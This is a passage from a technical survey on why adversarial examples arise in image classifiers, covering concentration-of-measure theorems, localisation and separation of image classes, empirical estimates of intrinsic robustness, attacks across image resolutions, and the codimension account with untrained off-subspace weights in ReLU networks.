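1. Keep only the part of the class that the classifier gets wrong. The relative entropy between this part and the whole class is ln(1/q), so the transport distance between them is at most σ√(2 ln(1/q)).
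2. Do the same for the safe members, those further than ε from any error. If their share is s, the distance is at most σ√(2 ln(1/s)).
3. Moving sand from the errors to the safe members takes at least ε. By the triangle inequality, ε is at most the sum of the two distances.
4. Let ε₀ stand for σ√(2 ln(1/q)). For any ε above ε₀, solving for s gives s ≤ exp(−(ε − ε₀)²/(2σ²)).

At ε = 2ε₀, the safe share is at most q, the original error rate. For a 1% error rate, 2ε₀ is 6.1σ. If the class is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, its members lie about σ√d from the centre, so a perturbation of 6.1σ is 11% of that distance at d = 3,072 and 1.6% at d = 150,528.

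The condition holds for spheres, Gaussian distributions and other distributions at least as sharply peaked. It still holds after a smooth generator transforms one of these distributions, which multiplies σ by at most L. For a Gaussian cloud with unequal spread, σ is the largest standard deviation in any direction. If a few directions account for most of the variation, 6.1σ can be as large as the cloud, and the theorem then sets no useful limit.

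Dohmatob also stated an l-infinity version in which the critical perturbation shrinks to ε₀/√d, but this corollary is false. Its proof assumes that any point within l2 distance ε√d of an error is also within l-infinity distance ε of it, which can fail when the two points differ in only one coordinate. For example, suppose a class has a standard Gaussian distribution and a classifier errs only on the 1% of points whose first coordinate exceeds 2.33. At d = 150,528 and an l-infinity limit of 0.016, the corollary implies that robust accuracy is at most 1%, but it is actually 99%.

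Dohmatob tested the l-infinity version on an MNIST network with 98% accuracy. The network's accuracy stayed high at first, then fell sharply as the perturbation limit grew. This result from one network does not establish a claim about all classifiers.

The theorem requires a classifier that makes some errors, but other transport arguments do not. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends bounds of this kind published in 2019 by Bhagoji and colleagues and by Pydi and Jog. The bounds come from pairing inputs from two classes that lie within 2ε of each other. An attacker can move both inputs in a pair to the same point, where the classifier can give only one answer, so it must get at least one of them wrong. If such pairs cover 30% of each of two equally common classes, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 85%.

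### Forcing a particular wrong label

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses which wrong label the model should return. This looks much harder in a high-dimensional space, because the region for one label may be small. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case. They assume that the original class has density at most U and that every label's region has a volume of at least V₀, whatever the value of d. With probability at least 1 − U · exp(−πε²), a random member of the class then lies within an l2 distance of

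ε + √(ln(1/V₀)/π)

of the chosen label's region. The second term is the distance that guarantees growth from volume V₀ to half of the cube. From there, a further distance ε covers nearly everything, as in the argument of Mahloujifar and colleagues.

The extra distance needed to choose the label does not depend on d, whereas ε grows like √d at a fixed mean squared change, so the extra distance shrinks toward zero relative to ε as d grows. If V₀ is one tenth, the extra l2 distance is 0.86, which raises a permitted mean squared change of 0.0001 by a factor of 6.5 at d = 3,072 but only 1.5 at d = 150,528.

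The result requires V₀ to stay fixed as d grows. With ten labels, the average region has a volume of one tenth, but individual regions can be smaller. If a region's volume shrinks exponentially with d, the extra distance also grows like √d, so its relative size does not vanish.

Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a theorem on targeted attacks in an appendix. In a normal Lévy family, if a label covers a fixed share of the probability, perturbations of order 1/√d can move 99% of inputs to that label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, writing later, knew of no earlier theorem on targeted attacks.

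### Which classifiers and data each theorem covers

| Theorem | Definition of an adversarial example | Data | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Corrupted instance | Class density at most U in the cube | Any that give the class at most half of the cube, including perfect ones |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, main result | Error set | Any distribution with concentration of measure | Any with an error rate above α(b₁) |
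| Mahloujifar and colleagues, appendix | Prediction change | Any distribution with concentration of measure | Any that do not give nearly all inputs the same label, including perfect ones |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Prediction change | Images from a smooth generator with Gaussian latent variables | Any with no label on more than half of the images, including perfect ones |
| Dohmatob | Corrupted instance | Each class satisfies the transport inequality | Any that make errors on the class |
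| Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | Corrupted instance with a chosen label | Class density at most U in the cube | Any that give every label a volume of at least V₀, including perfect ones |

The theorems that cover perfect classifiers define adversarial examples in a way that allows the true label to change. For a perfect classifier, the cube theorem shows that nearly every member of a class lies close to a different class, which is a property of the task rather than a fault in the classifier. Among these results, only the main theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues guarantees that the classifier mislabels the altered input.

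### The measured cost of choosing the label

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the targeted prediction on three image collections, with the images shrunk to four sizes from 64 by 64 pixels (d = 12,288) to 400 by 400 (d = 480,000). VegSeed shows seeds of 15 vegetables, and Food-30 shows 30 kinds of dish. ResynthDB contains pictures from ten AI image generators, and the task is to identify which one made each picture. At each size, they trained 16 models and attacked the one most resistant to untargeted attacks. The table shows how many times as much mean squared change a targeted attack needed to reach 90% success, averaged over target labels.

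| Collection | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| Food-30 | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| ResynthDB | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |

Targeted attacks therefore need perturbations two to four times as large on average, and up to 6.5 times as large for the hardest target label. They were possible for every pair of original and target labels. The ratio fell overall on VegSeed and Food-30, as the theorem predicts, but ended higher than it began on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to numerical fluctuations, since the perturbations there are extremely small. A change of model may also be the cause, because the most robust ResynthDB model had a different architecture at 256 pixels and another at 400.

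Food-30 gives the cleanest comparison because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust model at every size. The ratio for Food-30 fell at every step, but not quite as the theorem describes. If 30 labels shared the cube equally, the extra l2 distance would be at most about 1.0 at every size, but the measured gap between targeted and untargeted attacks, converted to l2 norms, grew from 1.7 to 3.2. The ratio still fell because the l2 norm of the untargeted perturbation grew faster, from 2.0 to 5.2.

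## Whether real images meet the theorems' assumptions

The theorems on unavoidable adversarial examples require data that are spread out. If a class is concentrated in a tiny part of the cube, its maximum density, U, is very large, and the cube theorem guarantees nothing about that class.

### Enlarging digits without adding information

Shafahi and colleagues examined the role of d by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. They proved that the best achievable robustness, measured by mean squared change per pixel, is the same at every size. Suppose that, for every classifier, a random digit of some class has an adversarial perturbation of l2 size ε with probability at least p. Then the same is true of the enlarged digits with l2 size bε, and the converse also holds. These two sizes give the same mean squared change per pixel, because the squared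 l2 size and the number of pixels both grow by a factor of b².

The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other.

1. Start with any classifier for enlarged digits. To classify an original digit, enlarge it and pass it on. A perturbation of size ε becomes one of size bε, so whatever fools the combined system at ε also fools the enlarged classifier at bε.
2. Start with any classifier for original digits. To classify an enlarged digit, average each block back into one pixel. Averaging shrinks the l2 size of a perturbation by at least a factor of b, so fooling the combined system takes at least b times the l2 size that fools the original classifier.

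As the digits grew from 28 to 56 and then 112 pixels a side, the theorem allowed the l2 size of the perturbations a network could tolerate to double at each step. Adversarially trained networks achieved this doubling, but ordinarily trained networks became less robust as the images grew, even as measured by l2 size.

Shafahi and colleagues suspect that their adversarially trained networks were close to the fundamental limit, partly because accuracy collapsed suddenly at a critical perturbation size, as the cube theorem predicts. The doubling is weak evidence that the networks were close to the limit, because any classifier that averages each block shows the same doubling, however far it is from the limit.

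They also compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (d = 3,136) with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same d (3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the images. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are nearly always alike, so digits fill little of the cube and U is large, while photographs vary more and have a smaller U. They did not measure U for either collection. If the digits are enlarged by copying pixels exactly, U is infinite because the enlarged digits have no volume in the larger cube. To give the data some volume, they add slight random noise to every pixel and apply the theorem to the noisy images.

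### What localised classes make possible

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. A class is localised at rate a (their term is "concentrated") if nearly all of its probability lies in a set of volume at most C · exp(−ad), where d is the input dimension and C is a constant. They proved that if a classifier has high robust accuracy against l2 perturbations of size ε, at least one class must be localised at rate ε. If the classes are equally common, all of them must be, though each set may hold a smaller share of its class's probability.

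The proof works in a ball of radius 1 and assumes that the data stay more than ε away from the ball's surface.

1. Let A be the region that the classifier assigns to a class. The safe inputs are the points of A that are at least ε from its edge.
2. Adding every point within ε of a safe input gives a larger set, which still fits inside A.
3. The Brunn-Minkowski inequality sets a minimum for this growth. The d-th root of the volume rises by at least ε times the d-th root of the whole ball's volume.
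4. Since A is no larger than the ball, the safe inputs fill at most (1 − ε)^d of A, which is less than exp(−εd).

When d = 3,072 and the perturbation is 5% of the ball's radius, less than 10⁻⁶⁸ of A is safe. A class can be classified robustly only if it lies almost entirely inside that safe part.

The contrapositive of the cube theorem has the same implication. If a classifier gives a class no more than half of the cube and resists a mean squared change of γ, most of the class must lie in a fraction exp(−πγd) of the cube or less. For a root-mean-square change of 8/255, the rate πγ is only about 0.003 per dimension. Because people recognise photographs despite small perturbations, Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably localised.

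Localisation is not enough for robustness, because all the classes might be concentrated in the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on separation. Suppose each class has a set that holds 99% of it, and at most 2% of any class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 97%. This classifier assigns a point to a class if the point is within ε of that class's set and not within ε of any other class's set. The proof of this second theorem relies on separation and never uses the volume of the sets.

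Pal and colleagues give an example of how a density can escape the earlier bounds. The data lie on a sphere of radius 1. Class 1 occupies the cap within an angle of 0.1 of a fixed point, and class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Within the cap, the density of class 1 rises steeply towards the centre, in proportion to 1/sin^(d−2) of the angle from the fixed point, so that a random member's angle is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.1. If class 1 were spread evenly over the cap, over 99% of it would lie in the outermost hundredth of the cap's radius at d = 500.

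The density of class 1 is infinite at the centre, so the sphere version of Shafahi and colleagues' theorem guarantees nothing. A flat cut along the edge of the cap is a robust classifier. A perturbation of 0.01 along the surface can move a tenth of class 1 to the edge and, in high dimensions, almost none of class 2, so robust accuracy is about 95% when the classes are equally common. If both classes had this kind of density, each centred on its own pole and reaching to the equator, a perturbation of 0.1 could move only 6% of points across the boundary at any d. If the classes were instead spread evenly over the two hemispheres, the same perturbation could move nearly every point across it once d reached a few thousand.

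These theorems do not show how to learn the classifier, because constructing it requires knowing the set that holds each class, and nobody can write down such a set for photographs of cats. Pal and colleagues point out that their results are therefore compatible with proofs that finding a robust classifier can be computationally hard even when one exists.

### Estimating concentration from samples

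Another way to test the theorems is to measure concentration of measure in real data. Under the error-set definition, we measure how slowly an error set can grow by finding, among all sets that contain a share q of the images, the one with the fewest images within ε of it. A classifier that errs on exactly that set has the highest robust accuracy of any classifier with an error rate of at least q. This accuracy is called intrinsic robustness, which the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes as the most that any classifier can achieve on a dataset.

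In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) were the first to estimate concentration from samples with a guarantee. There are too many possible sets to search, so they considered only simple ones. For l-infinity perturbations, each candidate error set was everything outside a limited number of boxes. Their algorithm picked out the images with the closest neighbours, grouped them into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. They proved that the best such set converges to the true optimum as the numbers of boxes and samples grow, provided the number of samples grows much faster.

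On CIFAR-10, the search found a region containing 5.9% of test images, with 18.1% of test images in it or within 8/255 of it. Concentration therefore doesn't prevent a classifier with 5.9% error from having a robust accuracy of 82%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network was much less robust. Its error rate was about 13%, so a fairer comparison is with a region of about that size, which grew to only 29% of images when expanded by 8/255. Attacks on the network succeeded on 53% of images. On MNIST the gap was small, with 10.7% for the network and 8.3% for the region.

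A better search overturned the MNIST result's suggestion that Mądry and colleagues' network was near the limit. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) replaced the boxes with half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat cut. Half-spaces are the slowest-growing sets for Gaussian data, and the distance from an image to a flat cut has an exact formula. Their algorithm tries cuts across the directions in which the images vary most.

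The brightest 5% of photographs illustrate why such a region can grow slowly. An l-infinity perturbation of 8/255 raises an image's average brightness by at most 8/255, so only images already within 8/255 of the brightness threshold can reach the region. The table shows the percentage of test data within the perturbation limit of the best region found.

| Data | Size of region | l-infinity limit | Boxes | Half-spaces | True value |
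|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% | unknown |
| CIFAR-10 | 5–6% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% | unknown |
| CIFAR-10 | about 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% | unknown |
| Gaussian, d = 784 | 5–6% | 1 standard deviation | 89.8% | 26.4% | 26.0% |
| Gaussian, d = 784 | 50% | 1 standard deviation | no useful result | 84.2% | 84.1% |

In the Gaussian rows, the box method missed a simple flat cut that grows to only 26%. Someone using only that method would have wrongly concluded that these data are highly concentrated, which shows how badly a search can fail in 784 dimensions.

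Prescott and colleagues distinguish three sources of error. The best set may not have the chosen shape, the sample may misrepresent the data, and the algorithm may miss the best set of that shape. More flexible shapes reduce the first error but make the other two worse. With 40 boxes on CIFAR-10, for example, the region grew to cover 13.7% of the images used to find it but 18.1% of new ones. Mahloujifar and colleagues also tried regions defined by neural networks and saw a large gap between results on the two sets of images.

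Sample size is a further obstacle at large d. Prescott and colleagues' guarantee for half-spaces requires samples in proportion to d · ln d / t² for an error of t. With t = 0.01, this is about 250 million samples for CIFAR-10 and 18 billion for 224 by 224 photographs, before multiplying by an unknown constant. In practice, the estimates converged with far fewer samples. For the Gaussian data, about 1,000 were enough to come within 0.01 of the true value.

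A low estimate is far more reliable than a high one. Once a search has produced a region, researchers can count how many new images lie near it, with an accuracy that does not depend on d. Finding a slow-growing region therefore refutes the claim that errors must lie close to most images. A fast-growing region may only mean that the search missed a slower-growing one, and such failures become more likely as d rises. The low values for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are good evidence that concentration does not explain the vulnerability of networks on these images, but the experiments used no image larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

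### Errors that a trained classifier would make

Finding a slow-growing region shows only that errors could be arranged harmlessly. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) object that no sensible training method would arrange them that way. They proved that, for two overlapping Gaussian classes, the slowest-growing error set is a half-space in the outer tail of one class. Every point there is far from the other class and easy to classify, but a trained model would make its mistakes where the classes meet.

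Zhang and Evans therefore restricted the search to regions whose images people find ambiguous. To measure ambiguity, they used a dataset of labels that many human annotators gave to CIFAR-10 test images. An image's uncertainty is 1 minus the share of annotators who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 90% choose the official label and 10% choose one other, the uncertainty is 0.2. The average uncertainty is below 0.1 over all test images, but it was between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust models misclassified. Zhang and Evans required the error region to have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17.

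For models with at least 8% error and an l-infinity limit of 8/255, this lowered the estimated maximum robust accuracy from 90% to 82%. The best model of the time reached 66%, and the top model on RobustBench in April 2026 reached 73.71%. The true limit could be higher than the 82% that Zhang and Evans treat as roughly the maximum, because their search again used unions of boxes. A better search might find an ambiguous region that grows more slowly, as happened when half-spaces replaced boxes.

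Ambiguous images also account for little of the measured vulnerability. When Zhang and Evans had a robust model abstain on the most ambiguous 2% of images, its robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%.

### How little of the cube photographs fill

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation directly at increasing resolutions. Their three collections contain 4,500 photographs of seeds (VegSeed), 15,000 of dishes (Food-30) and 17,411 AI-generated pictures (ResynthDB). They made the smaller versions by shrinking large originals, so the larger versions contain real extra detail, unlike an enlarged image of a digit.

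For each class, they found the directions in which its images vary most, second most and so on, and used these as axes. They then drew the smallest box along those axes that contains every image. The volume-decay rate is

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / d,

so the volume is exp(−λd), and exp(−λ) is the typical width of the box (the geometric mean over all d axes). The table gives average rates for single classes, and rates for each whole collection at the smallest and largest sizes.

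| Collection | 32 pixels | 48 pixels | 64 pixels | 96 pixels | Whole collection, 32 pixels | Whole collection, 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

A rate of 0.80 corresponds to a typical width of 0.45 per axis. Multiplying that width over 3,072 axes gives a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. For VegSeed at 96 by 96 pixels, the typical width is 0.05.

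At these rates, the cube theorem guarantees nothing for small perturbations. If a class fits inside a box of volume exp(−λd), its highest density U is at least exp(λd). At a mean squared change of γ, the theorem multiplies U by a term that shrinks like exp(−πγd), so it guarantees something only if πγ exceeds λ. With λ = 0.80, γ must exceed 0.255, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.505 per pixel. Painting an entire image mid-grey changes no pixel by more than 0.5, so the theorem applies only to perturbations large enough to erase the picture. With λ = 2.91, the root-mean-square threshold is 0.96, nearly the full range from black to white. A weaker theorem by Shafahi and colleagues guarantees only that at least one member of the class has an adversarial example, but it requires perturbations of essentially the same size.

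### How far to trust the volume estimates

The boxes depend heavily on artificial data. A VegSeed class has 300 photographs, which can vary in at most 299 independent directions. At 96 by 96 pixels, the images have 27,648 dimensions, so a box built from the photographs alone would have no volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore created at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. Along more than 27,000 axes, the box's width reflects these alterations rather than differences between photographs. The researchers describe the alterations as a numerical device and do not claim to have sampled the true distribution.

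The box may be too large, because the images need not fill it, or too small, because new photographs can fall outside it. Part of the rise in λ comes from having barely more samples than dimensions, since some of the computed axes are then directions in which the sample happens to vary little. For 30,000 independent samples from a Gaussian cloud, this effect would add about 0.03 to the rate at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.39 at 96 by 96. The measured rise for VegSeed is 2.11, so the effect could explain about a sixth of it. Altered copies of the same few hundred photographs are not independent, so the actual error may be larger.

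The cube theorem still doesn't apply. At a mean squared change of 0.0001, it guarantees nothing for any rate above about 0.0003, and the lowest rate for any class was 0.66. The estimates would have to be about 2,000 times too high for the theorem to apply. They also suggest that volume falls faster than exponentially, but this is less certain.

A high rate does not imply that the classes are well separated, either, because most of the localisation is common to all the images in a collection. On ResynthDB at 96 by 96 pixels, the average class has a rate of 2.70 and the whole collection 2.46. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check whether real image classes meet Pal and colleagues' separation condition. Little can be inferred from the rate alone, because enlarging digit images by copying pixels makes it infinite without changing the best achievable robustness.

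### Attacks at four resolutions

Because the theorems could not settle the question, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked trained networks, using images of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used four architectures: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a pretrained image encoder. They trained each architecture in four ways, which were normal training, adversarial training, and two defences that clean the image first, one with JPEG compression and the other with a denoising network. Across the four image sizes and three image collections, this made 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single size.

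The attack followed the gradient until the label changed, with no fixed limit on the perturbation. For each network, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues recorded the mean squared change large enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure, in millionths, for the most robust network at each size. The last two columns compare 400 pixels with 64, and the final one is calculated from the others.

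| Collection | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Fall in mean squared change | Rise in l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 | 15 times | 1.6 times |
| Food-30 | 315 | 149 | 87 | 57 | 6 times | 2.6 times |
| ResynthDB | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 22 times | 1.3 times |

On ResynthDB at 400 pixels, a root-mean-square change of less than half a grey level was enough. On Food-30 and ResynthDB, the mean squared change needed was about 5 to 340 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64 for every combination of architecture and defence, not only for the most robust networks.

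Whether larger images are easier to attack depends on how one measures the perturbation. An image 400 pixels on a side has 39 times as many coordinates as one 64 pixels on a side. If the l2 size needed to fool a network stayed the same, the mean squared change would fall 39-fold, so any smaller fall means that the l2 size rose. Measured by l2 size, the most robust networks became harder to fool as images grew. Mean squared change is the better guide to how visible a perturbation is, and it stays constant when one enlarges an image by copying pixels.

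Comparing the most robust network at each size can also mislead, because the most robust architecture changes. On VegSeed, it was EfficientNet at 64 pixels and ResNet-50 at the other sizes. Following the adversarially trained ResNet-50 throughout reduces the fall from 15-fold to 5.6-fold, almost the same as on Food-30, where that network was the most robust at every size. On ResynthDB, following one network makes the fall larger. Fooling the adversarially trained MobileNet that was most robust at 64 pixels took a mean squared change about 340 times smaller at 400 pixels, so even the l2 size of the change fell, from 0.93 to 0.32. Most of the MobileNet and ResNet-50 models on that collection became easier to fool by both measures.

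Accuracy without an attack also tended to improve with resolution. Under very small perturbations, a network for large images could therefore classify more images correctly than one for small images, even though an attacker needed a smaller perturbation to fool it on an image it had originally classified correctly.

The networks' input size cannot fully explain why smaller changes fool them on larger images. The CLIP encoder accepts only 224 by 224 pixels, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues resized every image to that size. Without any defence, fooling the CLIP models still took a mean squared change 6.5 to 26 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64. One possible reason is that an attacker who can alter only a 64-pixel image can change the encoder's input in just 12,288 of its 150,528 independent directions. Under Fawzi and colleagues' rule for random subspaces, that restriction would raise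 the required mean squared change by a factor of 12. The rule is only a rough guide here because the available directions are smooth patterns rather than random ones.

The training recipe may also have contributed. Adversarial training used up to 200 attack steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If that is the l2 size of each step, as is usual, no training perturbation exceeded an l2 size of 2. At that limit, the mean squared change would be 39 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64, so the networks for large images would have trained on fainter perturbations. Undefended networks showed the same trend, so this is at most a partial explanation.

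The averaging step in the proof for enlarged digits also applies to photographs, which helps narrow down the cause of the trend. Suppose a system shrinks a 256-pixel photograph to 64 pixels by averaging blocks of 16 pixels, then passes it to a robust 64-pixel network. The system is just as accurate as the small network on unperturbed images. It is also at least as robust, measured by mean squared change, because averaging cannot increase the mean squared change of a perturbation. On Food-30, such a system would withstand a mean squared change of about 315 millionths, while the best network trained directly on 256-pixel images withstood 87 millionths.

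The geometry of larger photographs therefore need not make a classifier more fragile per pixel, unless the classifier has to use detail that averaging removes. That exception may matter for ResynthDB, where the task is identifying which generator made a picture. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is strongest there because the task relies on weaker cues.

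## Low-dimensional data inside a high-dimensional space

Photographs vary in so few of the available directions that the training data don't determine a network's output along most of the others. Suppose one class is at the point (−1, 0) in a plane and the other at (1, 0), and a linear classifier classifies points by the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Any positive w₁ classifies the training data perfectly, whatever the value of w₂. If w₂ is ten times w₁, a vertical move of just over 0.1 is enough to change a point's classification. An image classifier can have thousands of weights that, like w₂, the training data don't constrain.

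The codimension account attributes adversarial perturbations to these unconstrained directions. It resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilted-boundary account, except that here the data do not vary at all in those directions. If it is correct, the smallest successful perturbations should move inputs off the surface containing the data, and should become easier to find as codimension grows.

### Tubes and the decision axis

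Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model each class as a surface of dimension m in d-dimensional space. Their tools come from surface reconstruction, the problem of recovering a shape from points sampled on it. An attacker may start anywhere on a class's surface and move a distance of up to ε, so a robust classifier must correctly classify every point in the tube of radius ε around that surface.

The decision axis is the set of points that are equally close to two classes and no closer to any other. If the classes are two parallel planes, the axis is the plane halfway between them. The distance R from the data to the axis, called the reach, is half the smallest gap between classes. No classifier can be robust at every point to perturbations larger than R.

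The axis depends on the norm used to measure distance. For concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the l2 axis is 0.15 from the inner sphere everywhere, but by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula the l-infinity axis comes within an l2 distance of 0.033 of it. That distance shrinks roughly as 1/√d as the dimension d grows. They conclude that no boundary can be optimally robust in every norm, and that we should expect a network trained to resist l-infinity attacks to do worse against l2 attacks.

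This conclusion is correct, but the spheres do not quite prove it, because the sphere halfway between them has the best possible worst-case robustness by both measures, 0.15 in l2 and 0.15/√d in l-infinity. Two greyscale images do prove it. The first is entirely black, and the second has one white pixel and is mid-grey everywhere else. The largest difference in any pixel is 1, so the best l-infinity robustness is 0.5. A classifier that achieves it must give the first image's label to every image whose pixels are all below 0.5. If all the pixels are only just below 0.5, the l2 distance to the second image is barely more than 0.5, so a perturbation of that size can change the second image's label. At d = 3,072, a flat boundary halfway between the two images would withstand an l2 perturbation of 13.9.

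### Balls around the training points

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right answer within a ball around each training example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared an idealised version of it with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The idealised version guarantees correct answers only within R of each example, while the nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. Suppose every point on a class's surface is within δ of a training example from that class.

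1. A point in the tube is within ε of its own class's surface, so it is within ε + δ of a training example with the right label.
2. The other classes are at least 2R from that surface, so their examples are at least 2R − ε from the point.
3. The nearest neighbour therefore has the right label if δ is less than 2(R − ε).
4. The ball-based classifier is sure to be right only if the point is inside a ball, which requires δ to be at most R − ε.

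Halving the permitted spacing greatly increases the number of examples needed in many dimensions. For two parallel flat surfaces with R = 1, the ball-based method needs (2/√(1 + ε))^m times as many examples, or about 18,000 times as many at ε = 0.5 and m = 20. The ratio depends on the intrinsic dimension m and does not grow with codimension.

Codimension matters when the balls have the same radius as the tube. Most of a high-dimensional tube's volume is close to its outer edge, where each ball has narrowed almost to a point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built a dataset from two squares, each 20 units wide and 2 units apart, with 225 training points on a grid in each. Balls of radius 1 around these points cover both squares, but by their formula they fill at most 0.7% of the tube of radius 1 when d = 502. Balls wider than the tube can fill it if there are enough training points. For example,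 if every point of a square is within 0.86 of a training point, balls of radius 1 contain the whole tube of radius 0.5 for any d.

A network also does not behave arbitrarily outside the balls, so the theorem does not establish how adversarial training works in practice. In experiments on the two squares, adversarially trained networks became easier to fool as codimension rose. Increasing the training set from 450 to 6,498 points helped, but a nearest-neighbour classifier with only 450 points was still more robust.

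The comparison on MNIST is less convincing. Under l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.5, a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy on adversarial examples that reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' robust network to zero, but the attack had targeted the network. A perturbation of 0.5 can turn any digit into the same uniform grey, so every classifier's true robust accuracy at that limit is close to chance. An attack that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier succeeded against it, and the robust network resisted the resulting images.

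### Whether perturbations point off the surface

Another experiment used two concentric circles as the classes and placed them in spaces of increasing dimension. Ordinary networks became steadily less robust as codimension rose. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured how many one-step gradient perturbations pointed within 10° of the directions perpendicular to the circle. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the share of random directions that would do so, calculated for this report.

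| Codimension | Adversarial perturbations within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At low codimension, the attack clearly tends to leave the circle. At codimension 500, nearly every direction leaves it almost at a right angle, so finding that the attack does too no longer supports the account. A better test is to find out why a network is sensitive in those directions and whether removing the cause makes it robust.

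### Weights that training never changes

A cause that can be proved for simple networks appears in the work of Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Their data lie in a flat subspace of dimension m. The network has one hidden layer of n ReLU neurons, and its output is

f(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x),

where the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. Each first-layer weight starts as a random number with variance 1/d. The output weights uᵢ are fixed at 1/√n or −1/√n.

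1. The gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by some number.
2. Every training input lies in the subspace, so each update moves wᵢ only within the subspace.
3. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value, however long training lasts.
4. That part has no effect on the output for any input in the subspace, so neither training loss nor test accuracy reveals it.
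5. An attacker who steps off the subspace does change the output through it. The perpendicular part of each wᵢ has a squared length of about (d − m)/d, and the contributions of the active neurons add up.

If k neurons are active at an input, the slope of the output in the steepest perpendicular direction is, with high probability, at least

√( (k/2n) · (d − m)/d ).

With half of the neurons active and m much smaller than d, this is about 0.5.

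A steep slope at one point does not prove that an adversarial example exists, because neurons can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore constructed a perturbation that accounts for this. It has the same direction for every input, apart from its sign, and its l2 size is at most

8√2 · |f(x)| · (n/k′) · √(d/(d − m)),

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weights favour the other class. If that is a quarter of the neurons, the bound is about 45 times |f(x)| when m is small. For inputs with coordinates of about 1, the input itself has length √d, which is 388 at d = 150,528 and 28 at d = 784. For an output of 1, the guaranteed perturbation is therefore 12% of the input's length in the first case and longer than the whole input in the second.

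The l2 size depends only weakly on codimension. At d = 3,072, reducing m from half of d to 26 lowers the bound by 29%. The effect is clearer in mean squared change, which is proportional to 1/(d − m).

The proof also requires d − m to be at least 32(n − 1)ln(n²d), which allows at most three hidden neurons for MNIST-sized inputs and about 200 for 224 by 224 photographs. Melamed and colleagues consider this requirement a limitation of their technique. The bound on the slope does not depend on this requirement.

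### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If leftover random weights are the cause, shrinking them should help. Melamed and colleagues proved that starting training with weights √(2d) times smaller than usual reduces the perpendicular slope to at most 1/√d. At that slope, changing an output of about 1 would take a perturbation roughly as long as the input.

Another remedy is l2 regularisation, also called weight decay, which multiplies every weight by slightly less than 1 at each training step. The perpendicular weights receive no other updates, so T steps multiply them by (1 − ηλ)^T, where η is the step size and λ is the penalty strength. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and d = 3,072, shrinking them as much as the first remedy does takes about 87,000 steps.

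One experiment tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, using MNIST digits projected onto the 32 directions in which they vary most. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by a larger factor increased the perturbation needed to move an input out of its correct class, both for attacks confined to directions perpendicular to those 32 and for unrestricted attacks. It made almost no difference to attacks within the 32 dimensions. This is good evidence for the mechanism when the data really are confined to a subspace.

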